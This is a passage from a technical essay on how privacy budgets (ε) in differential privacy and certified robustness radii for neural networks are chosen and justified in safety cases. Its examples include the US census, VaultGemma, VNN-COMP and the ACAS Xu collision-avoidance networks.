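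In 2023, the Bureau's researchers published a more careful analysis showing that an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million especially vulnerable people with 95% accuracy. These people differed from the most common group on their block, so a guess based on their neighbours would have been wrong. This largely answers the objection about chance, though people can still disagree about how much harm such a disclosure does.

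The Bureau adopted differential privacy because of the reconstruction, but it chose the final ε mostly to meet demands for accuracy. Its first demonstration data, in 2019, had a total ε of 6, and many users of census data found the errors too large. By April 2021 the total was 12.2, and the Bureau was tuning the noise for redrawing electoral districts. In any area with at least 500 people, it wanted the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

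Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested the April data and found that it systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts. They also found that someone could still use the data to predict a person's race accurately from their surname and the make-up of their neighbourhood. Differential privacy doesn't promise to prevent that kind of inference.

In June 2021, after more comments from users, the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, made up of senior officials, chose a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing. Judson and Feigenbaum fear that organisations often leave this choice to engineers, but here officials with public responsibilities made it. In its account of a later, more detailed release, quoted by Khavkin and Toch, the Bureau calls the parameters "primarily policy-driven" and describes a duty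 to balance good statistics against confidentiality.

Even this well-documented decision doesn't have a single ε. Pilgram and colleagues give 18.19 for the final setting. The Bureau measured its noise with another parameter, ρ (rho), which a standard formula converts to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The data on people had a ρ of 2.56 and the data on housing had a ρ of 0.07. Adding them before converting to ε gives a ρ of 2.63, and with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ the formula gives an ε of 18.19. The Bureau converted each part separately, using a tighter formula that gives 17.14 and 2.47, and added the results to get 19.61. The heart study's 17.14 covers only the data on people. Someone looking for a precedent could cite any of these ε values for the same release.

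At values this high, the theorem alone gives little reassurance. The Bureau also tested its new system against attack, and Pilgram and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a larger ε can still protect privacy. For a safety case, the test is more useful than the committee's approval because it shows how well a known attack works against the chosen setting.

The lawsuits over the new method challenged the noise it adds. Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the Bureau would give it false figures for drawing districts, and 16 other states supported it. In June three federal judges refused to block the method, largely because the Bureau hadn't yet released the data and any injury was speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September. In September 2025 a group of Florida Republicans sued over the use of differential privacy in the census.

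The judges in the Alabama case didn't decide whether an ε of 19.61 was a good choice, but the dispute shows why pressure on a public agency may favour a larger ε. Mayors and demographers notice when a town's population looks wrong, while residents can't tell how much a table reveals about them.

### Limits inside companies

An internal Microsoft policy for private machine learning limits each user's total ε to 4 over six months. This helps prevent a common abuse, in which every team chooses a modest ε and nobody adds them up. It also stops engineers from continually raising the budget whenever a model performs poorly.

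But the maximum that a policy allows can become the default. For a feature that suggests email replies, Microsoft's researchers tested a method with ε from 0.5 to 4, using 3 as their main setting. The company then deployed the feature with ε at 4, the most its policy allowed, and raised δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷. The largest factor by which an attacker's odds can grow is exponential in ε, so, ignoring δ, it rose from about 20 to about 55. Khavkin and Toch describe the change in ε as a 33% weaker guarantee, which understates its effect.

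The limit of 4 also resets every six months, so someone whose emails contributed throughout two years could reach a total of 16. Khavkin and Toch report that the value was chosen because of the policy, but they report no explanation of why 4 is safe enough for people's emails.

LinkedIn's post analytics tell authors what kinds of people viewed their posts. An author who sees a single view from a small company might be able to work out who it was. LinkedIn used an attack of this kind to set its privacy parameters, so the amount of noise it adds is tied to a harm users would recognise. However, Khavkin and Toch found that LinkedIn hadn't disclosed the exact parameters or the privacy unit, so outsiders can't check how much protection the noise provides.

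LinkedIn has published figures for another product, which lets marketers query data about its users. A single query has an ε of 0.15, but the monthly limit for one analyst is 34.9. A safety case that quoted only the per-query figure would be badly misleading.

Google tightened its privacy settings before releasing search data. Its researchers had tested a system at ε = 6 for each user. For the Google Trends tool, they lowered ε to 2 for each search query and left out any query from fewer than 50 people, because rare searches can point to one person, such as someone with an unusual illness. But a person who makes many different searches can still accumulate a large total ε.

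The people whose data was used had no say in choosing ε in any of the deployments that Khavkin and Toch examined. Individual choice would be hard to arrange for a census, where everyone must take part, but a phone that adds its own noise could in principle let its owner decide how much to add.

### Which reasons a safety case can use

A precedent helps to justify a privacy budget when the earlier organisation has published its own analysis of harm, and the organisation citing it can show that its data, privacy unit and likely attackers are similar. Suppose a hospital has to defend an ε of 2 for each diagnosis. Apple used an ε of 2 per day to count which types of health data people track on their phones, but citing this would show a reviewer only that a large company had accepted the number for a different purpose.

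The hospital could also explain that its model becomes useless at any smaller ε. That matters because a model doctors can't use has no benefit to weigh against the risk. Inaccuracy can also be dangerous. Khavkin and Toch note that a badly chosen ε could threaten lives when a private model guides the dose of a drug. But a leak harms patients just as much even if the model needed their data. If the hospital can't get a useful model within the limit on harm, it has a reason to withhold the model or look for a safer design.

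A policy shows that someone with authority accepted the risk, and it can stop a team from quietly increasing ε. Whether it also shows that the risk is tolerable depends on how the organisation chose the limit. If Microsoft had derived its limit of 4 from an estimate of how much a leaked email could harm someone, another company could examine that estimate and perhaps reuse it. Without such an estimate, a reviewer can treat the policy as good evidence of discipline, but it does little to show that the system is safe.

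A measured attack is directly relevant to safety because it tests what someone could learn at the chosen setting. However, the organisation still needs a limit to compare the result with, and a better attack might later exceed that limit. The hospital could therefore best defend its ε by deriving it from the harm to patients, then using the attack results to check the finished model. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) offers one way to derive the budget, in which the organisation first limits an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive. The paper notes that there is still no standard approach.

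## How robustness radii and verified input regions are chosen

Researchers who certify image classifiers are even more open about copying their numbers from one another than companies are about copying privacy budgets. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) say they picked their settings "to align with recent literature", using radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. These radii limit the change to each colour value separately, whereas randomized smoothing limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. At 8/255, an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

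Copying a radius from earlier work makes sense in research, because researchers can't compare two training methods tested at different radii, but a safety case needs another reason for choosing its radius.

### Where the standard values come from

One early paper did start from the precision of a sensor. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy observed that an ordinary digital image stores each value in 256 steps and discards anything finer. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer over a difference too small for the file to record. The change that made their classifier label a panda as a gibbon was about one step in size.

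That argument supports a radius of about 1/255, but researchers soon used much larger ones. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to resist changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on handwritten digits, then publicly challenged others to break them. The digit network is the one that later failed when attackers drew on the background. Other researchers adopted the same limits. RobustBench, a leaderboard launched in 2020, ranks models by how well they withstand attacks of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger images.

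The choice of smaller radii probably depended more on what could be proved. In 2018, Eric Wong and colleagues published proofs for CIFAR-10 at both 2/255 and 8/255, and could certify far more images at 2/255. Proofs get harder as images get bigger, and current work on TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) uses 1/255, which happens to be the only radius the 2014 argument would support.

The usual noise levels for randomized smoothing are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, following a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. The noise is added to make the proof work and isn't modeled on any camera. Noise of 0.25 typically moves each value by 64 steps out of 255, and noise of 1.0 by the whole range from black to white. The noise level also limits the radius an engineer can certify. The maximum radius given earlier, 1.91 for noise of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, becomes 0.95 at a noise level of 0.25 and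 3.81 at 1.0. Because more noise also reduces accuracy, Cohen and colleagues reported results at several levels to show the trade-off. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had reached 71% at the same radius.

Engineers must choose a noise level early, because a network usually needs training on noisy images before its certificates are useful. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify images up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method runs the network once per image, instead of 10,000 to 100,000 times, and approximates the noise's effect. A safety case that used it would have to justify the approximation as well as the radius.

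Apart from the 2014 point about rounding, none of these values comes from measuring an attacker or a sensor.

### What networks can prove at these radii

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, who organise an annual competition for verification tools, report some of the best recent figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The figures cover six networks trained with current methods, each checked by a leading verifier on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy, which Mangal and colleagues call verified robust accuracy, is the share of images whose labels are both correct and certified.

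| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, specialised design | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |

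At the radius researchers cite most often, the strongest network in the table mislabels almost half of ordinary images. That error rate would be too high for most products, whatever the certificate covers.

A network can also resist attacks without anyone being able to prove it. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network purely against attacks at 8/255. It labelled 73.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 42.0% correctly under a strong set of attacks. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and could not prove robustness for any of them. The provable network in the table, which learned partly from this one, was 20 points less accurate on ordinary images and slightly worse against the attacks.

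Certified accuracy also depends on computing time. At 2/255, Ladner and colleagues compared the network in the table with a wider version, which had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If every unfinished proof had succeeded, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% to 72.6%.

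### How the competition sets its problems

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and 13 tools took part in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one benchmark, a set of related problems, can total at most six hours.

That six-hour cap influences the problems more than any account of risk does. One benchmark has 1,080 properties of small text classifiers at 20 seconds each, and another has 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers at 480 seconds each, so both total exactly six hours.

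The people proposing benchmarks then adjust the difficulty. For networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, they changed the size of the input region and the permitted error according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. For a set of image classifiers, the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, discarded every picture that an attack could get misclassified or that a simpler method could already verify.

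Leaving out easy problems and known failures is a sensible way to compare tools, since a problem that every tool solves doesn't separate them. But the results then can't be used to estimate how often real networks are safe. Proving 80% of such a set doesn't show that 80% of ordinary pictures are secure.

Some benchmarks use regions with a physical meaning. In one, the input region is a movement of a robot's camera, which is much closer to what an engineer worries about than a change in pixel values. But the example movements are 0.00001 metres, a fraction of the width of a human hair, and 0.00025 degrees. A robot rolling across a floor would presumably shake its camera by far more.

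In the text benchmark, by contrast, each region is the smallest box that contains a set of generated rewordings of a sentence, each converted into a list of 30 numbers. This at least ties the region to sentences that mean the same thing. But the box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and a rewording that wasn't generated may lie outside it.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known verified input regions belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Even after heavy reduction, the table takes more than 2 GB, and a current flight computer may have only 512 MB of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table.

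Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It picks one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height.

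In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. The input region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where exactly head-on is about 3.14
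- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

At these speeds the aircraft close the distance in less than a second, so the advice would come too late to help if they were at the same height. The heading condition also covers only intruders angled slightly to one side, because the mirror-image headings are negative. The property rules out only "clear of conflict", so a network that advised a hard turn into the intruder's path would satisfy it.

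The first property, about a distant and much slower intruder, applies from a distance of 55,947.691 feet, which is 0.6 on the rescaled inputs that the network receives. The two speed limits, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, rescale to 0.45 and −0.45. Someone chose round numbers in the network's units rather than taking the distance from an aviation standard.

The outer limits of the system's inputs are better justified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) traces the permitted ranges to the published standards for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. For example, the standards cap ground speed at 600 knots and specify the times over which the system must project an encounter. An engineer can defend such a range by citing the standard's requirements for what the aircraft must handle, but needs a separate argument that the smaller boxes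 inside it cover the situations that matter.

Both kinds of bound describe only the network's numerical inputs. Christensen and colleagues note that other researchers define the operating conditions more broadly, including weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A proof about one piece of advice also doesn't show that two aircraft will miss each other after a series of them. Showing that requires a model of how both aircraft move.

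Checking even narrow properties can expose faults. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers checked a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

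Verification has become much faster since Katz and colleagues began, when checking some of these properties took days and some checks never finished. VNN-COMP now allows 116 seconds per problem. This limit keeps the total time for the benchmark's 186 problems just under six hours and is unrelated to flying.

### Checking every point on a grid

Christensen and colleagues make the whole system agree with its table, rather than proving selected properties. They run a trained network on every entry and store each input it gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small backup table. In use, the system checks the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. They call the combination a safety net. A system with a badly trained network would be just as correct, but it would need a larger backup table.

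The tests used two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The system for horizontal turns uses 40 networks, each with 53,792 possible inputs. The system for climbing and descending uses nine, each with just over four million. The networks were right on 99.65% and 97.77% of inputs, respectively, and the complete systems take up 4.8 and 223 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for a full table.

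Here, "every" means every point on a grid. A real intruder is almost never exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds its position to the nearest one before looking up the advice. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's direction, about one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. If an intruder is 10,000 feet away, rounding could then shift its recorded position sideways by up to 785 feet. The original system instead blends the values from neighbouring grid points. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, proved agreement across the whole space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

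The quality of the table also limits the guarantee, since the networks reproduce any bad advice in it. The tested systems cover much less than the standards require. The horizontal one fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second and covers traffic only out to 56,000 feet, although the standard calls for detecting head-on traffic at about 85,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, at a similar spacing, the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion inputs for each part of the system.

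A computer can check a billion inputs one by one, but the number of possible images is far too large to check this way, even for a small photograph. Checking every input therefore works only for systems that take a few numbers.

### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tried proofs on a larger problem. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project, whose report came out in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings taken over time. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate, so an error is less dangerous than in a system that steers the aircraft.

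Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the estimator into a public test problem, which VNN-COMP uses in three sizes. Its properties are:

- Stability: if a few readings change by a limited percentage, the estimate stays within set bounds.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift steadily in one direction, the estimate responds in the right direction. Worse signs of wear, for instance, shouldn't lengthen a bearing's predicted life.
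- Expected range: if the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in a certain range too.

(VNN-COMP calls the first of these robustness. In aviation, as Cofer explains, that word refers to inputs near the edge of the operating conditions.)

The benchmark's stability tests change 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%, and its monotonicity tests use shifts of 5% to 20%. Ladner and colleagues present these as settings to vary, along with the network's size, and don't say that they represent the error of any particular sensor. An engineer could replace the percentages with the tolerance on a sensor's data sheet, which is easier to find than what an unknown attacker could do.

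The number of readings allowed to change is a more serious limit. In a proof that lets 16 readings change, all the others stay fixed at their recorded values. The next flight will produce slightly different values for nearly all of them, so its readings will almost certainly fall outside every region of this kind.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wanted properties that hold across the whole input range. To make the problem manageable for existing tools, they instead checked a representative set of points from the test data. They leave to future work how well those points represent the rest. Each local result may be a proof, but extending the results to the whole input range relies on sampling, as ordinary testing does.

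The tools reached their limits with larger networks. To get further, Kirov and colleagues combined proofs with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. EASA concluded that formal methods need more development before they can handle models with many inputs.

A later aircraft example shows how demanding even a modest region can be. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, presents a small research network that predicts the stress on an aircraft part from 216 measurements of load. The stability property allows every measurement to change by up to 5%, and requires

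l(x) ≤ f(z) ≤ u(x)

for every input z in that region. Here f(z) is the predicted stress, and l(x) and u(x) are the lowest and highest acceptable predictions around the original input x. About 45% of 1,000 test points failed. An engineer could make most of them pass by shrinking the 5% or by widening the gap between l and u, so a safety case has to justify both. For the gap, it could use the amount of extra stress the part can bear.

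### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA doesn't prescribe a radius. In its current guidance, Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers for evidence that a model is stable and robust across all its operating conditions, including unusual cases. It also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs, but concedes that the usual statistical limits are too loose for large networks.

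In 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation, extending the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits the requirement about new inputs into one for a limit derived in advance and one for a check on the finished model. In their view, exhaustive checking against a table meets the second requirement, but the first would still be hard to meet for a large network.

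Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, found no regulatory guidelines on which tools developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. The ForMuLA report deliberately recommended no tools. It fed into a larger research project whose task, according to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, was to recommend methods and tools for the various requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade the regulator that both its input region and its tool are suitable.

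Cofer suggested in 2023 that this might succeed first for networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. He thought such networks could qualify even for the most critical functions, but that networks that process images could not yet. He also thought ordinary testing against requirements might be nearly enough for functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

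### When computing cost sets the limit

Most of the limits in this section depend at least partly on what a computer could finish in time. Limits chosen this way can still be good, as the software proofs by Anthropic and Theorem show. The proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. They cover every input under 64 MB rather than a sample and, as EconoTimes reports, rule out memory errors and failed internal checks as well as crashes.

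A company that uses one of these libraries can make its software measure each file and reject any that are too large, so that the library only receives files within the proven size range. The check takes almost no computing time. Nothing suggests that a 65 MB file is more dangerous than a 63 MB one, so if customers need to open larger files, the company can count the files it rejects and look for other evidence about them.

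The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, an assumption a company can check. Most computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so a company would have to run the proven version on RISC-V hardware or obtain a new proof.

An aircraft can also detect when its speed or distance is outside a verified region, but it can't reject the situation as a program rejects a file, so it needs a fallback. In a demonstration Cofer describes, the aircraft carried a conventional backup planner alongside the neural network, and a monitor compared their plans and chose between them. With this arrangement, a small verified region may be acceptable, provided the backup is safe and the aircraft switches to it early enough.

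A robustness radius can't be checked this way, since a company can't see how much someone has changed an incoming picture. A team that certifies its network at 2/255 because the verifier runs out of time at 8/255 would need evidence that attackers can't or won't make larger changes.

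## Where the formal threat model and the actual risk differ

Running a verifier on a faster computer or adding noise to lower ε doesn't help if the harm comes from something the theorem doesn't describe, such as a fact that appears in forty training documents or an image that someone has rotated. Engineers can close some of these gaps by choosing a better parameter. Others require a different theorem, and a few involve harms that no theorem about the system could rule out.

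### Privacy for a sequence of text

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start and released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is strict compared with most deployed systems. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 750 words of English.

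Google's engineers made the sequences by cutting up long documents and packing short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to a person or even to a document. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. This raises the limit on how much an attacker's odds could grow from a factor of 7.4 to 1.2 million, though a calculation using the full privacy curve would give a lower limit.

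In a blog post introducing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". This slightly overstates the protection, since an attacker's odds can still grow by that factor of 7.4. They also say that the model will generally be able to supply a fact that occurs in many sequences, and someone's home address could easily be on forty web pages.

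In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half verbatim 7.6% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. Google's own test, on about a million samples spread evenly over the training data, had found no memorized text. Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that VaultGemma had trained on their passages, but if it had, the result would still be consistent with the theorem.

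Lowering ε is an inefficient way to close this gap. To give a person with forty sequences a total ε of 2, Google would need an ε of 0.05 per sequence. It's usually better to change the unit that the guarantee protects, for example from a sequence to a user. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, gives the example of a bank account number that appears in several of one user's records. A user-level guarantee would cover all of those records together. Sinha and McKenna also prefer user-level protection wherever the data clearly maps to users.

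Text from the web seldom shows which snippets describe the same person. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) points out that working this out is part of what an attacker tries to do, so the engineers would have to solve the attacker's problem first. Emails are easier to sort, but if the engineers assign each one to its sender, as in one of the guide's examples, they don't protect the people whom others write about.

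Even a company with user accounts may choose the wrong unit of privacy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often assume one data point per user, which fails for any service that logs every interaction. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) warns against treating a web cookie as a person. Someone who opens a new private browser session for each embarrassing website looks like many users, so the people who care most about privacy get the least protection. The company could link the sessions to fix this, but it would then have to store more personal information.

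### Pretraining data outside the accounting

Many developers add noise only when they fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on their own data. Google has been promoting this approach too. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma to show that private training works at scale, but defined the threat as an attacker who extracts a company's fine-tuning data.

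Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a public language model on its patients' notes with an ε of 3. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover anything the model had already memorized from the web, and wouldn't even if the hospital lowered ε to 0.1. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* that a model can harm people by repeating web text that developers tend to treat as harmless because it is public. They also question the accuracy reported for private fine-tuning, because the "private" data in the standard benchmarks is no more sensitive than the public data and often resembles it. A hospital's notes may look much less like web text, and the method may then work less well.

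The same theorem closes this gap if developers apply it to pretraining as well, as Google did, but the model gets much worse. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scores 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google rates VaultGemma as about equal to non-private models from five years earlier. (Even VaultGemma relies on a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that Google had built without privacy.)

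### When records are related

ε limits an attacker's advantage at telling members from non-members, assuming that both groups come from the same population. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse et al., 2020) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a city has several hospitals with slightly different patients, and only one supplies the training data. An attacker can then identify likely members by looking for the kind of patient that this hospital treats.

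In the extreme case, where all n training records are identical, the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε), which rules out almost nothing for any realistic n. Humphries and colleagues also divided real datasets into two dissimilar clusters and trained a model on one of them. Standard attacks could sometimes identify the training records perfectly, even when the model was trained with differential privacy.

They don't regard this as a flaw in differential privacy, and the experiment's design shows why. All the non-members came from other clusters or hospitals, so the attacker never had to distinguish a patient in the training data from another patient of the same hospital. If the hospital had left someone's record out of the training data, the attack would probably have flagged that person anyway. The attacker learns which hospital's patients a person resembles, and deleting one record would hardly change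 that.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) distinguishes the effect of changing a person's answer from the effect of changing the attribute it reports. In one example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, however closely the two are related. But Ada's genes also affect Byron's answer, so changing her genes could change both answers and multiply the probability by as much as e^(2ε). A safety case can therefore use ε to claim that Ada's answer adds little to her risk, but it can't use the same ε to claim that the survey reveals little about her genes.

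Protecting the household instead of the person is enough for a family. That approach doesn't work for an infectious disease, because one patient may have infected hundreds of others. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) argues that a meaningful guarantee would then have to compare the release with one from a database that has no records.

Pufferfish is a different theorem for data of this kind. The engineer lists pairs of secrets, such as "Ada has the disease" and "Ada doesn't", and the probability distributions θ from which the data might come. For every listed pair sᵢ and sⱼ, every θ and every output w, the computation M must satisfy

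e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(X) = w | sᵢ, θ] / Pr[M(X) = w | sⱼ, θ] ≤ e^ε

*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) uses this form. The probabilities include whatever Ada's status implies about Byron's record, so the guarantee accounts for the correlation. However, it holds only for the listed secrets and distributions, so it may be useless if the engineer is wrong about how a disease spreads.

Pufferfish losses also don't generally add up over several releases. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* proves that, to make them add up, engineers should build a differentially private mechanism and translate its ε into a Pufferfish ε. The hospital would then add the same sort of noise as before, but its ε would reflect how its patients are related.

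### Facts about groups

Differential privacy is designed to allow people to learn general facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. Amin and colleagues discuss label differential privacy, a variant where this is a particular problem. It treats everything about a person as public except one label, such as a diagnosis. If the trained model shows that the public details predict the diagnosis well, patients can no longer plausibly deny having the disease, almost regardless of ε.

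A version of Pufferfish called attribute privacy can hide a fact about a whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have HIV. That would suit a hospital whose model has another purpose. But the developers of a model meant to detect early dementia from scans can't hide the link between scans and dementia. The hospital has to decide whether publishing that link does more good than harm, and it can't use a privacy theorem to do so.

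### An attacker stronger than any real one

A formal threat model can also assume a stronger attacker than a system actually faces. Differential privacy has to hold against an attacker who knows every training record except one and has narrowed that one down to two candidates. Humphries and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that this attacker is often unrealistically strong. The usual accounting for private training also assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate update, although people who download a model normally see only the final version.

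A large ε may greatly overstate the danger. Amin and colleagues estimate that one analyst, exploring a dataset in the ordinary way with private queries, could reach an ε of 50 in a single session. Some of that work may be harmless, but plainly unacceptable procedures also satisfy the limit at 50, so ε alone can't be used to tell them apart. They ask what the theorem contributed if a company justifies its system by how well it resists attacks in practice.

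Lowering ε is the wrong remedy here, because the extra noise protects against an attacker who doesn't exist. A theorem that assumes a weaker attacker, such as one who sees only the finished model, can sometimes prove a smaller ε for the same noise. The company must then keep the intermediate updates secret and say so in its safety case.

### Converting between distances

Robustness certificates use several measures of distance, and a radius that sounds large in one can be tiny in another. An attacker who can change each of n input values by up to a can move the input a straight-line distance of up to a√n by changing every value by the full amount. A certificate with a straight-line radius of r therefore covers this attacker only if a is at most r/√n.

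*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses this conversion for a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. The table applies it to one of Li's datasets and to two image sizes, with every value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | Number of values | Change to every value that a radius of 1.16 covers | Radius needed to cover 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
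| Traffic features an attacker can set | 14 | 79/255 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.3/255 | 1.7 |
| Colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 12.2 |

For the largest image, a guarantee needs a radius of 12.2 to cover a change of eight steps to every value. That is more than three times 3.81, the maximum radius for 100,000 noisy copies at a noise level of 1.0. Converting in the other direction weakens the guarantee just as much. A proof that allows each value to change by 8/255 covers a straight-line distance of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value.

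Engineers therefore can't get a better parameter for large images and need a proof in the measure that fits the attacker. Converting a guarantee from another measure works well when there are only a few inputs. Li adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes. On two of the three datasets, the median certified radius was 1.8 to 5 times the radius needed to cover a change of 0.05 to each of these features.

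The certificate treats all other features as fixed. These include averages of the time between packets, which an attacker could shift by behaving differently for long enough.

### Rotation, lighting and physical objects

Brightening the larger image by 10 steps moves it a distance of 15.2. An engineer could in principle aim for a radius that large, but the classifier would also have to give the same answer when an 8 by 8 block of pixels is repainted from black to white. With 100,000 copies, the noise would need a standard deviation of four times the range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

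A theorem about brightness itself is far easier to satisfy. The engineer adds one random shift to the whole image, instead of separate noise to each value, and takes a vote as before. Two shifts in brightness add together, so the formula for the certified radius still works, with the shift in place of the distance. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 10 steps and the vote shares are 0.99 and 0.01, the answer provably stays the same for any shift of up to 23 steps, as long as no value reaches pure black or white.

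Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or sideways shifts of an image. Here too, an engineer can certify a range of angles or positions. Rotation is harder to certify than brightness because a computer has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns a picture. Turning it by 3 degrees and then by 4 doesn't give exactly the same image as turning it by 7, so the proof has to allow for the difference.

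A guarantee against stickers requires another theorem. Li mentions a method that classifies separate patches of an image and combines the results. Suppose there are 64 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one vote. A 10-by-10-pixel sticker can touch at most four of them. If all four votes move from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead falls by eight, so a lead of nine or more is safe wherever the sticker goes. The parameter is now the sticker's size, which an engineer can compare with what real attackers do.

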